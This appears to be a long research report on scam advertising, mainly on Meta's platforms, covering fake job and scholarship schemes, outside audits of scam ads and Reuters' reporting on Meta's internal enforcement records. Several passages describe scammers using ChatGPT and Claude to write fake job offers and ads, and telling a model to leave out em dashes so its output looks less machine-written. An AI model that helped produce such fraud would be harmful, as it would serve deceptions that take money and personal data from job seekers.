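The inspector general's February newsletter covers student-aid fraud, in which criminals apply for government aid under other people's names. One ringleader in Wisconsin used the identities of nearly 300 people to seek more than $989,000. A fake scholarship form could collect the details needed for this fraud, but the inspector general doesn't report that any ring obtained its names that way. In one Michigan case, ring members recruited people to hand over their details.

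There is also little evidence for claims that scammers use AI to build scholarship websites. In June 2026, FOX 47 News, a local US broadcaster, reported that fraudsters create convincing scholarship sites with AI, and quoted an expert from Scholarship Owl, a company that helps students find scholarships. The article includes no example of such a site. It advises families to look for a secure web address, a privacy policy and contact details, but AI can write a privacy policy in seconds. The expert's advice never to put a Social Security number or bank details in a scholarship application is more useful, because it works however convincing the website is.

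The closest documented cases are fake universities. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michigan authorities had shut down a bogus university whose AI-generated website copied the design of the real Eastern Michigan University. The trade publication Inside Higher Ed had counted 40 fake university sites with signs of AI, such as repetitive language and blurry backgrounds in images. A fake scholarship fund takes much less to set up than a fake university, so someone has probably built one with AI, but published examples are hard to find.

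### What AI companies have seen

*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a scammer who posed as a hiring manager from real companies to get personal information from job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. The scammer pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rewrite it as a native speaker would. Claude also helped with interview questions and a more convincing story about the job. Anthropic banned the account and could not confirm that the scam had succeeded.

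The text-message scam that OpenAI reported in June 2025 got further. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to translate their chats with recruits, but they also used it to generate the opening job offers. One offer went to a group of eight phone numbers, and one recipient left immediately.

The first WhatsApp and Telegram messages after that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were routine greetings that the operators could reuse for any recruit without a model. AI was most useful to them once a conversation became individual. OpenAI could see "employees" demanding refunds, so at least some had paid. Real users were also defending the supposed employers on social media, perhaps because they had received small payouts and still believed in the job.

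OpenAI's July 2026 report on the Poipet network describes the clearest case of AI-generated job ads. OpenAI doesn't say whether the network paid a platform to show them, or whether anyone answered. The scammers' messages suggest that the operation had contact with hundreds of targets, but that figure covers its investment, romance, gambling and impersonation scams. The job ads were probably meant to bring in workers instead. Someone who took such a job and ended up trapped in Poipet might never appear in statistics on money lost to job scams.

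The strongest evidence that AI-written ads bring in victims comes from the fake dating agency in Indonesia. According to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to write promotional text and ads, then pressed the men who joined to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thinks they probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The agency offered romance, but its tasks and rising payments closely resemble a task scam, so the same kind of ads could presumably have worked with a job offer. This estimate doesn't measure how many of the men would have joined after seeing an ad written by a person.

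Some scammers also try to hide their use of AI. OpenAI found in October 2025 that operators, probably in Cambodia, had told the model to leave out em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots. The company estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The two uses are hard to compare, because a person checking a suspicious job offer mostly protects themselves, while a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people.

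None of these reports can show how common AI-assisted job scams are. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and that they aren't typical. Asking a chatbot to correct the grammar of a fake job ad isn't novel, so a report probably wouldn't include it.

### A police warning that looked like a scam

Stricter screening would catch more fake jobs, but it would also catch posts that only resemble them. *Taiwan Job Scam Warning*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, deals with one such false positive. It concerned an unpaid post that did not go through ad review, but Meta's software likewise had to recognize a job scam from its wording.

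In October 2024, a Taiwanese police department shared a picture of cartoon pigs and a bird in police uniform on its Facebook page. The text listed typical signs of a job scam, such as high pay, no required experience and easy money, and the caption gave the number of an anti-scam hotline. In July 2025, Meta's automated system removed the post under its rules against human exploitation. The department appealed, and a human reviewer upheld the removal. Meta restored the post only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

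Meta explained that it trains its classifiers to find the signs of a violation, and that educational posts containing those signs are rare. A police warning may contain more of them than a real scam, because it lists them together. Meta did not use a large language model in the classifier or for a second opinion, though it said it was now using such models to improve the classifier's training data. A model that processes the whole caption would probably have interpreted the post correctly. But the human reviewer could also have read the caption, and missed the hotline, several key phrases and the fact that the post came from the police.

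Meta's written rules may also cause trouble for honest employers. They prohibit job offers that combine a vague description with a promise of quick money, and posts that mention vacancies without any information about the job. A small restaurant that writes "we're hiring, message us" could break the second rule. A scammer can comply by having a language model invent a detailed job, which takes a few seconds.

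The Board also searched public posts from Taiwan for phrases such as "easy money". Most results came from individual accounts posting in job-search groups. Many seemed coordinated, with the same text and usually the same pictures appearing in several groups on the same day, sometimes within minutes. More than half told readers to make contact through an outside app such as WhatsApp or LINE. The search would only have found scams that used those phrases, but it suggests that the people behind these posts could still get them published by copying and pasting, without using AI to vary them.

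Taiwan requires platforms to remove scam ads within 24 hours of being notified. The Board worries that Meta may therefore concentrate on ads, and that scammers who find ads harder to place will move to organic posts. This concern is plausible but unproven, since the Board offers no figures from before and after the law took effect. Such a shift would also be hard to detect in an audit that looked only at ads.

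The Board overturned the removal and made one formal recommendation. Meta's systems already flag posts that show signs of job fraud or labor exploitation but don't meet the confidence threshold for removal. The Board wants users to see a notice when they react to such a post, comment on it, share it or click an outside link in it. The notice could describe common recruitment scams, point out that the user is leaving Meta's platforms, and suggest blocking or reporting the post. The Board wants it available in every language Meta supports. Unlike the Board's orders to restore posts, its recommendations aren't binding, but Meta has to respond to them.

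The Board preferred this to lowering the confidence needed for removal, which would also take down more warnings like the police department's. It also urged Meta to get better at recognizing anti-scam posts and to make the scam detection in Messenger more prominent.

Like an identity check, a notice can make sense when the suspicion is too weak to justify removing a post. But it would probably appear often on posts from small employers who ask people to apply by WhatsApp, and users who saw it on too many real job ads would learn to ignore it.

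## Large audits of scam advertisements of all kinds

The published collections of fake job and scholarship ads give little idea of how many people saw the ads. Some audits of scam ads in general measure views, or at least how much the scammers spent. Nearly all of these audits rely on Meta's ad library.

An auditor usually starts by searching the library for a keyword, country or advertiser's name, or by downloading ads in bulk with software. To decide which ads are scams, the auditor can follow each link and check the website against records of known scam sites, find out whether the offer exists, or look for complaints about the advertiser. Ads with the same website, payer or text probably come from the same operation, so the auditor groups them before adding up advertisers, impressions or spending.

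Investigate Europe's *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* describes a team of four at a Vienna institute who still search Meta's library by hand for investment scams and other illegal content and ask Meta to remove what they find. The institute is a "trusted flagger" for Austria, an official role under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

The data available to auditors depends on the country. In the EU and the UK, transparency rules require Meta to publish impressions for ordinary ads. In the US and Canada, it publishes them only for ads about "social issues, elections or politics". Those ads stay in the library for seven years, while other ads disappear when they finish running or when Meta removes them. A job ad that ran only in Egypt would probably have no public impression count, which may be why Group-IB gave none for the job ads it studied.

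### Ads and impressions in the EU and UK

The largest audit comes from Gen Digital, the security company that owns Norton. In *The Scam Ad Machine*, Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026) collected 14.57 million ads that ran on Meta's platforms in the EU and UK over 23 days and checked where they led. They classified 4.51 million of them, or 30.99%, as linking to scams, phishing or malware. Those ads drew 304 million of the 10.76 billion impressions, or about 2.8%.

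The two shares differ so much because the average scam ad drew about 67 impressions, compared with about 1,040 for other ads. The second part of Gen's *The Scam Ad Machine* describes scammers running many short-lived ads on small budgets, so that some keep running when Meta removes others. Suppose an honest shop spends $1,000 on one ad and a scammer splits $1,000 across a hundred. If both pay the same price per impression, the scammer has 99% of the ads but half of the impressions.

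The share of impressions measures exposure. On average, about one in 35 ads that users saw was a scam, but Meta targets its ads, so some people probably saw many more and others almost none. The 31% figure is more relevant to the workload of ad review, which has to judge every ad, however few people will see it.

Even 2.8% is a lot, about 13 million scam impressions a day. Meta doesn't publish the prevalence of scam ads, and this figure is the closest outsiders have to it. For comparison, Meta estimates that violent and graphic content makes up about 0.15% of Facebook views, though that is a share of all views, not only views of ads.

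Corrons and colleagues also found that ten advertisers ran 56% of the scam ads. Those ads drew 58 million impressions, about 23 each and 19% of the scam total, so banning the ten would have removed less than a fifth of the exposure. Measured by impressions, they didn't cause most of the harm, although Corrons and colleagues attribute a majority of it to a small number of advertisers. The ten averaged about 11,000 ads each for every day of the study, far more than anyone could write by hand, but software that turns a shop's product catalog into ads could produce that many without generative AI.

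The study covers only ads with English text, so the 31% doesn't describe ads in Polish or Italian. This limit probably also explains why the UK had more than half of the scam impressions, despite being much smaller than the EU. In its follow-up, Gen leaves out the limit and says that roughly one in three ads approved in the UK and EU was a scam.

The researchers relied on Gen's own detection tools, as Norton's *Meta scam ads* also explains, and give no error rate for them. Moderate errors would have little effect on the estimated share of ads that were scams. If the tools wrongly flagged one honest ad in 20, the true share would still be about 27%. The estimated share of impressions is more sensitive to errors, because honest ads received far more impressions than scam ads. If wrongly flagged ads received 1% of all impressions, they would account for more than a third of the 304 million impressions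 attributed to scams.

The tools probably missed some scams too. According to Gen, Meta's data may give the web address displayed in the ad instead of the address of the page that opens. If a recruitment scam ad links directly to WhatsApp, a link check would probably count it as harmless because WhatsApp is a legitimate service. Corrons and colleagues don't say how many of the scam ads they found offered jobs.

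### Scammers among the biggest political advertisers

For *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, published in October 2025, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, looked for high-spending scammers. It examined the first 15 pages of Meta's lists of top political advertisers for each of four periods, from a single day to 90 days. It counted an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria, including offering benefits that fact-checkers had found to be fake, using tactics that the FTC warns about, and having multiple complaints from people who said they were victims.

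The group identified 63 such advertisers, which had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million on them. Many promised government money that didn't exist. One ad advertised a $5,000 "Inflation Buffer Grant" to families, and another linked to a form where people entered a name and email address to receive a "$5,800 card". Like scholarship scams, these ads offer free money from an official-sounding source, with a deadline and a form.

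Some of the 63 advertisers were closer to aggressive marketers than to scammers. One offered a free tumbler and enrolled people in a subscription when they paid for shipping, and another promoted an investment newsletter. The $49 million is the 63 advertisers' lifetime spending on all political ads, including honest ones, so it overstates what they spent advertising fake benefits.

All 63 advertisers had to pass a stricter check than most, because Meta requires US political advertisers to submit an official ID and a US mailing address. Identity checks kept Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, but the American cases suggest that a check alone does little if Meta lets verified advertisers keep advertising after repeated violations. Meta had removed ads from all 63 in the previous 12 months, and 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025. Six accounts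 had each spent over $1 million before Meta disabled or deleted them.

Meta's decisions about identical ads were often inconsistent. Senior Health Daily USA ran 59 identical copies of an ad for a fake spending card. Meta removed more than three quarters of them, and a new batch ran the following month. In another case, Meta took down nine of ten versions of an ad and left the tenth up. Because these ads had the same content, Meta could have removed the rest without a better classifier by applying the decisions it had already made.

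Other scammers have used the same approach since then. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) found more than 20 pages that had spent over $3.1 million on ads for concealed carry permits, many of them for a "national" gun permit that doesn't exist. At least ten of the pages appeared to belong to a single network.

A list of top spenders works well for finding the advertisers that bring a platform the most money, but it misses scammers with budgets of a few hundred dollars, including many recruitment scammers.

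### What stayed online in Canada

*Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40 Facebook pages that ran scam ads during Canada's 2025 election campaign. The ads imitated news reports from broadcasters such as CBC and CTV and led to fake articles in which politicians appeared to recommend an investment platform, usually with a first deposit of about C$350. The researchers found the pages through their own browsing, tips from the public and keyword searches. By April 16, Meta had disabled only about 40% of them.

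A week later, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, had a list of 83 pages, about half of them still up. On April 24, Meta had taken down 41% in the morning and 55% by the end of the day. New pages started posting each morning, and Meta removed them during the day. A single removal rate can therefore be misleading, since it depends on the time of day. Removing an ad in the evening also didn't help people who had seen it that morning.

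The scammers also reused a small number of headlines and pictures throughout the campaign, so they evidently didn't need a generator to produce a new ad every time. A fake CBC broadcast appeared on April 10, 11, 13 and 16 in slightly altered versions, even though Meta had indicated that it took some of these videos down. Software that looks for exact copies misses such edits, but the kind of similarity matching that Google described in 2024 should catch many of them.

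Most of the advertisers hadn't declared their ads as political, so they avoided Meta's identity check. Lavigne and colleagues spent less than an hour writing a script to test whether software could have caught the undeclared ads. They gave 90 screenshots to a small open model that runs on a laptop, asked it about each one three times and took the majority answer. It was right about political content 94% of the time and missed only three political ads. This is good evidence that Meta could have flagged the ads, but recognizing a politician's face is much easier than recognizing a fake employer.

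One page had declared its ads as political, so the library showed their cost. Its five ads each ran for one to four hours and together drew around 10,000 impressions for about C$1,000. At that price, the scammers needed three people to make the minimum deposit for every 10,000 impressions to cover the cost of the ads. One of the five, with a deepfake of Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, cost about C$500 to show. Other pages seem to have reached far more people. The researchers estimate that one post from a page called College Enter drew roughly 100,000 views.

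They also surveyed 2,656 Canadians, 24% of whom said they had come across a post or webpage imitating a news outlet in the past month. The follow-up report treats this as the share who had encountered these ads, but the question also covered unpaid posts and websites. Of those who had seen such content, 60% said they recognized it as fake immediately and 40% only later. People who never realized it was fake would have answered "no" or "not sure", so the survey probably undercounts the people most at risk.

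### The same stories in 25 countries

Bitdefender's *Global Scam Machines* describes 310 paid ad campaigns that the Romanian security company tracked on Meta's platforms between February 9 and March 5, 2026. They ran in at least 25 countries and more than 15 languages, and most led to investment scams. About 40% of the campaigns used a story about a celebrity's secret will, 35% used one about a banker storming out of a television interview, and 25% used one about a politician being exposed or arrested. Each country's version used local names and a local broadcaster. The fake job ads that Group-IB described varied in much the same way.

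Bitdefender counted more than 26,000 "sightings" of these ads but doesn't define the term. It may have counted the same ad many times, and each sighting may represent thousands of impressions. The company also doesn't say how many honest ads it checked, so readers can't work out what share of ads were scams. Poland and Italy come first in its ranking, but that may partly reflect where Bitdefender looked.

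Bitdefender later reported more than 400,000 sightings from over 12,000 campaigns in 13 Asia-Pacific countries between January and April 2026. The 15-fold difference from its earlier report does not measure growth in scam ads, because the later report covered a different region for a longer period and also included ads for health products and other goods.

### How many of the ads were generated

None of these audits can show what share of scam ads were made with the help of AI. Most of them searched for scams and recorded AI use only incidentally.

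| Audit | How the auditors established AI use | Share of scam ads it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Corrons and colleagues, EU and UK | They did not test for it | No figure |
| Tech Transparency Project, US | For some videos, comparison with transcripts of the real events | "Some" of the ads |
| Lavigne and colleagues, Canada | Their own judgment, plus the original clip behind one video | Seven videos of Carney, with no total number of ads |
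| Bitdefender, 25 countries | No method given; deepfakes described in one Romanian case | No figure |

The strongest evidence of manipulation comes from comparing the ads with transcripts. One scam ad used video of the speech Donald Trump gave in the White House Rose Garden on April 2, 2025, and showed him promising Americans $5,000 each. The real transcript contains no such promise, which proves that someone altered his words but not which tools they used. The Tech Transparency Project made a similar comparison for a podcast interview with Elon Musk, but doesn't describe one for every deepfake it reports.

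In Ghana, DUBAWA examined 11 ads for investment platforms and relied on visible flaws, such as lip-sync errors, robotic speech and unnaturally smooth faces, as evidence of AI. Journalists at two television stations confirmed that the programs in the ads had never existed. A broadcaster's denial is good evidence of fraud but doesn't show whether AI was used, since an actor or an ordinary video editor can also fake a news program.

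The seven fake Carney videos are the clearest Canadian cases of AI generation. *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025), by DFRLab, a partner in the research, also describes deepfake images of party leaders apparently injured or under arrest. It is less clear whether a person or AI wrote the articles. Lavigne and colleagues call them "(AI-)generated", with the "AI" in parentheses, and traced one largely to a column in the *Calgary Herald*. Another reworked a real CBC story. A scammer who wants text that sounds like Canadian news can copy it as easily as generate it.

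Bitdefender found signs of manual work in scammers' campaign labels. One label contained a typing error, which the company takes as proof that a person typed it. Others carried the suffix that Russian-language advertising software adds to a duplicated campaign. These labels suggest that some of the repetition came from an ordinary copy function, though they can't show who wrote the ads.

Finding AI in a scam ad also means little without knowing how often honest advertisers use it. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, flagged one of every 11 Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands as containing AI-made media. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use, so auditors can't rely on labels to count generated ads. The Tech Transparency Project also found no AI disclosures in the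 deepfake ads it examined, although Meta requires them for political ads.

### What the libraries leave out

Auditors mostly see the ads that a platform has failed to catch, and only for as long as the ad library keeps them. In Canada, some ads weren't in the library even after running for more than a day. Ads not declared as political disappeared from it altogether once they were removed, and the Social Media Lab, another Canadian research group, had only its own screenshots as evidence. An auditor who searches late will therefore find fewer scams both on a platform that removes them quickly and on one that erases the record. Meta has also cleaned up the results of library searches that regulators were likely to make, according to internal documents reported by Reuters.

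For the same reason, outsiders can't check Meta's removal totals. Responding to a lawsuit in a statement to the US seniors' organization AARP, Meta again cited the more than 159 million scam ads it removed in a year. The 4.51 million scam ads Gen found in 23 days would come to about 72 million in a year, from English-language ads in the EU and UK alone. That extrapolation is generous, because some of those ads had started running before the study began, and Meta may have removed some later and counted them in its total. Still, it suggests that the ads Meta removes don't vastly outnumber the ones it lets run.

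The content in the library may also differ from what Meta approved. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* describes scam ads that change after approval, and other scammers show reviewers a harmless page. Ad review covers only the content Meta is shown, whether a person or a model wrote it, so better detection of generated text or images would not help against these ads.

### Comparisons with earlier years

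To show that generative tools have increased the number of scam ads, an audit would need a measurement made the same way before the tools were widely available. Gen's study covers 23 days and has no earlier counterpart. Lavigne and colleagues believed that the supply of fake news ads had grown since the election campaign began, but they based this on a steady stream of tips and on how easily they could find complaints.

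In one of the few comparisons over time, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analyzed more than 90,000 ads from Meta's library and found that Medicare scams had drawn about 215 million impressions in a year, according to the Miami Herald. The personal finance site FinanceBuzz reports that this was nearly six times the total for all previous years combined, which implies fewer than 40 million impressions before then.

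The rise is large, but it is hard to attribute to AI because scammers may have switched to Medicare from other subjects or spent more on ads. Scam ads on political topics were not rare before. In October 2024 the US newsroom ProPublica reported that eight deceptive advertising networks had placed more than 160,000 ads about elections and social issues, and that Meta had shown them nearly 900 million times.

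Some of the largest operations also predate the current tools. I Love My Freedom, the advertiser with the free tumbler, had spent nearly $2 million on Facebook ads by March 2020, according to a HuffPost report that the Tech Transparency Project cites. Five years later it was still among the 50 biggest political advertisers on Meta's platforms in the US, and it used much the same method of offering something free and then charging the customer's card.

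## Meta's internal records on scam advertisements

Meta can count every ad it shows, while outside auditors can count only the scam ads they find. Some of Meta's own estimates became public in late 2025, when Reuters published three investigations of internal documents that the company's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written over the previous four years. Reuters published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* on November 6, an article on advertisers in China on December 15, and *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* on December 31. The Pulitzer Prizes republished all three after honoring the reporters.

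Reuters quoted and summarized the documents, so readers depend on its selection. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's work against fraud. He disputed several figures and interpretations, but he did not call any document fake in the replies Reuters printed.

### Revenue and impressions

Late in 2024, Meta staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of the company's revenue for the year, or about $16 billion. The category also includes ads for illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, so scams alone accounted for less. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, because many of the ads were legitimate. He declined to give that number. Meta told the technology newsletter Platformer only that fraud brings in less than 10% of revenue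 (*Meta has a scam problem*).

Stone also said the estimate was meant to validate planned spending on enforcement. A team justifying that spending has some reason to err on the high side. But executives then used 10.1% as the baseline for their targets of 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027, so they seem to have trusted it enough to plan with it. The 2027 target is still more than half of the baseline.

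In a document from December 2024, staff estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta's apps have more than three billion daily users, so this is an average of four or five ads per person each day. Another document from late 2024 put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year, around 4% of Meta's total. Corrons and colleagues estimated that scam ads drew 2.8% of impressions in the EU and UK, which is of the same order, although their estimate covers different places and a later period.

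The two internal estimates imply that scammers paid about $1.30 per thousand impressions. The Canadian page whose costs were public paid about C$100, and the Reuters test ads cost about $15 per thousand people reached. Two campaigns are weak evidence, and ads are much cheaper in some countries than in others. Still, the gap suggests either that most of the 15 billion impressions were in countries where ads are cheap or that one of the estimates is far from correct.

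It is also unclear whether the 15 billion includes many fake job ads. In November 2024, staff wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those that impersonate a brand or public figure. That is also $7 billion a year, so it is probably the same category of ads as the 15 billion. An ad from an invented employer doesn't impersonate anyone, so it may fall outside that category.

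Meta staff counted organic scams, which don't involve paid ads, separately. In a December 2024 presentation, they estimated 22 billion organic scam attempts a day, including fake classified ads and dating profiles. Scam job posts that weren't paid ads would presumably also count as organic.

### Bans, strikes and penalty bids

Before each auction, Meta's systems estimate the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when this estimate is 95% or higher, which amounts to treating one wrongful ban as equally bad as 19 missed scammers. Reuters does not date the document that contains this threshold.

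In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids", which make suspected scammers below the 95% certainty threshold pay more to win an auction. Reuters doesn't report how much more. The Reuters test ads cost about $8 per inquiry, so a scammer who takes $500 from each victim would break even if one in 62 people who inquired paid. If the penalty doubled the price of an ad, one in 31 would have to pay. That would make a scam with thin margins unprofitable but might not stop a lucrative one. An honest small employer with a suspicious-looking new account would pay the penalty too.

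Meta earns more from each ad a penalized advertiser still buys, so it has a reason to prefer penalties to bans. But Stone said tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalties reduced scam ads, and Meta did not profit from the change overall.

Staff noted that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta chooses ads according to each user's interests. Someone who clicks on one fake job ad while looking for work could then see several in their feed.

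Meta's strike rules, as staff described them in 2024, let a small advertiser collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before the company blocked it. Reuters does not say whether fake jobs count as financial fraud. If each fake ad has a 5% chance of passing review, an advertiser who submits eight will get at least one through about a third of the time. Other documents describe "High Value Accounts" that could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access.

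Naming scam advertisers inside the company did not always get them removed. In 2025 an employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. More than six months after one of these reports, Reuters checked five accounts from it and found two still running. Meta took them down after Reuters asked about them.

In February 2025, staff wrote that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. For the first half of the year, that limit came to about $135 million, including revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. If the team had used the entire limit on "higher risk" scam ads and made no errors, it would have removed less than 4% of them by revenue.

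Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support this, because cutting the share of revenue from prohibited ads from 10.1% to 7.3% in a year would mean giving up almost 19 times as much revenue as the limit allowed, unless other ads filled the space. The limit may have applied only to one team or one kind of action. Still, the manager in charge told staff to be cautious because of "specific revenue guardrails", so the limit probably influenced decisions even if Meta could have exceeded it.

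Fake job ads were a low priority in earlier years too. In 2022 Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams upset advertisers and public figures. Job seekers have much less influence over Meta than brands that buy ads. Stone said the company has since substantially expanded the staff working on scam ads.

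### The list from the Singapore police

In the fall of 2024, the Singapore police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in Singapore. Meta staff compared them with the company's written policies and found that only 23% (about 34) violated those policies. In a presentation, they described the other 77% as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Meta did not act on this group, which included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets, and job ads falsely claiming to be from major technology companies. Reuters printed no reply from Meta on this point.

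The structure of Meta's rules may explain how an ad for a fake job at a real company could comply with them, even though Meta bans scams. Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* aims to protect people from being deceived out of their money, property or personal information, but it bans only attempts to defraud people by listed methods, starting with loan scams. *Unacceptable Business Practices*, Meta's rule for ads, likewise prohibits offers that use "identified" deceptive practices. A scammer who uses an unlisted method can therefore defraud people without breaking the rules.

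Meta stated the same aim in the October 2, 2024 version of its fraud policy, around the time its staff reviewed the list. Reuters doesn't say which rules the staff applied to the job ads or how close the ads came to breaking one.

Even a perfect classifier trained on the decisions of Meta's policy staff would have blocked only the 34 scams that broke the rules and let the other 112 run. Meta would have measured its recall as 100%, while the police would have measured it as 23%. The training method that Liu and colleagues describe rewards a model for reasoning faithfully from the written policy, so a model trained that way would probably miss the same kind of scam more consistently. An estimate of scam prevalence based on that policy would also leave out the 112.

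Nor does a scammer need generative AI to exploit a gap like this, since a copied vacancy would do just as well.

Meta could close part of the gap by requiring job ads in a company's name to come from an account the company controls or has approved. Reviewers would then check the account instead of judging the wording, so the rule would work equally well on generated and handwritten ads. It would also block recruitment agencies, which often advertise other firms' vacancies honestly, until the employer approved them. It would not stop ads for invented employers.

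The police's examples were not a random sample and probably consisted of scams that people had complained about or that Meta had left up, so the 23% is weak evidence about scam ads in Singapore as a whole. The list may also have mixed paid ads with organic posts. But Meta staff found a similar gap elsewhere. In April 2025 they discovered that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads, and one employee wrote that current policies "would not flag this account". Stone said Meta removed the ads for other reasons.

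Meta and the Singapore police have since worked together more closely. AFP's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, the police have helped its investigators find and dismantle whole networks of scammers. This approach may avoid the problem with the written rules, because a link to known criminals can justify removing an account whatever its ads contain.

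### The China team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese firms can advertise on them to people abroad. They spent $18.4 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024, up from $7.4 billion in 2022. According to the article on China republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta calculated that about 19% of the 2024 total came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Staff also believed that roughly a quarter of such ads worldwide came from China.

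In April 2024, staff told the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company needed to invest significantly to reduce the harm. Meta created a team for China with stronger enforcement tools, and during the second half of 2024 the share of Chinese revenue from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and dropped other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

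Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He told Fortune and others that Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. He also said that in 18 months Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them. These statements do not explain why the share rose again. In a document from February 2025, managers wrote that they would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads elsewhere, and would only keep China's share of global harm from growing. Stone later said that Meta chose this to concentrate on the most serious risks to users worldwide.

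The episode is the best evidence in the documents that enforcement makes a large difference. Scammers had cheap text and image generators throughout 2024, yet Meta halved the share of its Chinese revenue that came from banned ads in about six months. That share does not show how many ads ran or how many people were scammed, and it combines scams with gambling and other banned ads. At 2024 spending levels, the drop of ten percentage points comes to about $900 million in revenue over six months, nearly seven times the limit that staff described the following February.

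Much of the problem came from the protected accounts that Horwitz also used for his test. Human review of a flagged ad can take days or never happen, and the ad keeps running in the meantime. Staff acknowledged that the delay gives scammers time to reach a large audience.

In May 2025, Meta staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had generated $28 million in rule-breaking ads in one month. More than three quarters of the money came through protected accounts. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled them, and another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million, a tenth of the total, and expected advertisers to move their spending to other accounts. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the numbers were not final and that the company had removed many dozens of accounts.

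Meta also used penalty bids against a large advertiser, Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among its 200 biggest worldwide. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and it responded by charging the company more. Meta later cut ties with the firm but did not tell Reuters when. Reporters looking for the firm's headquarters found a residential street in a mountain town, where the listed address did not exist.

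### Cleaning up the ad library in Japan

In 2024, Japanese regulators complained about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser, and staff noticed that regulators were using Meta's ad library as a simple test of how well the company handled scams.

Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used when searching for scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted any ads that looked fraudulent from both the ad library and Meta's platforms. After a few months they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator praised the decline in fraudulent ads, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

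Staff wrote that the purpose was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams. Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the ads disappeared from the platforms as well as the library, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on Facebook and Instagram.

Each deletion did protect users, as he says, but the searches were supposed to be a sample of what was on the platform, and Meta was cleaning up the sample more thoroughly than the rest. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and 1,000 of them contain the words regulators search for. Deleting those 1,000 removes every scam from the search results but only 10% of the scams from the platform.

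Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" and used it in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. It also changed the library so that searches show only active ads by default, which hides the ones Meta has already blocked. Staff also had Meta's systems recheck every ad that appears in a new search. This is useful, but auditors may trigger the removal of some of the ads they are trying to count.

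Audits that begin with a keyword search, as some in Canada did, may therefore find fewer scams than users see. Studies that download ads in bulk, as Corrons and colleagues did, should be less affected. A fall in keyword results over the years would not show that scam ads had become rarer unless researchers could separate out the effect of these changes. It isn't known whether Meta's keyword lists include phrases typical of fake job ads, such as "daily income", because Reuters mentions only examples like "free gift" and "guaranteed profit".

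### Traces of generative AI

Reuters lists AI tools for making ads among the causes of the rise in fraud, but it cites no Meta estimate of how many scam ads were AI-generated. Its reporting therefore doesn't show how common generated images or text were among the 15 billion daily impressions.

The most specific finding about AI comes from Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired in 2024 to study why its Chinese business produced so many banned ads. Propellerfish reported that advertisers use AI to make fake documents in case Meta tries to verify them. If verification means uploading a picture of a business license, a generator can make that picture nearly as easily as it makes the ad. Checking the license number with the registry that issued it would avoid this problem.

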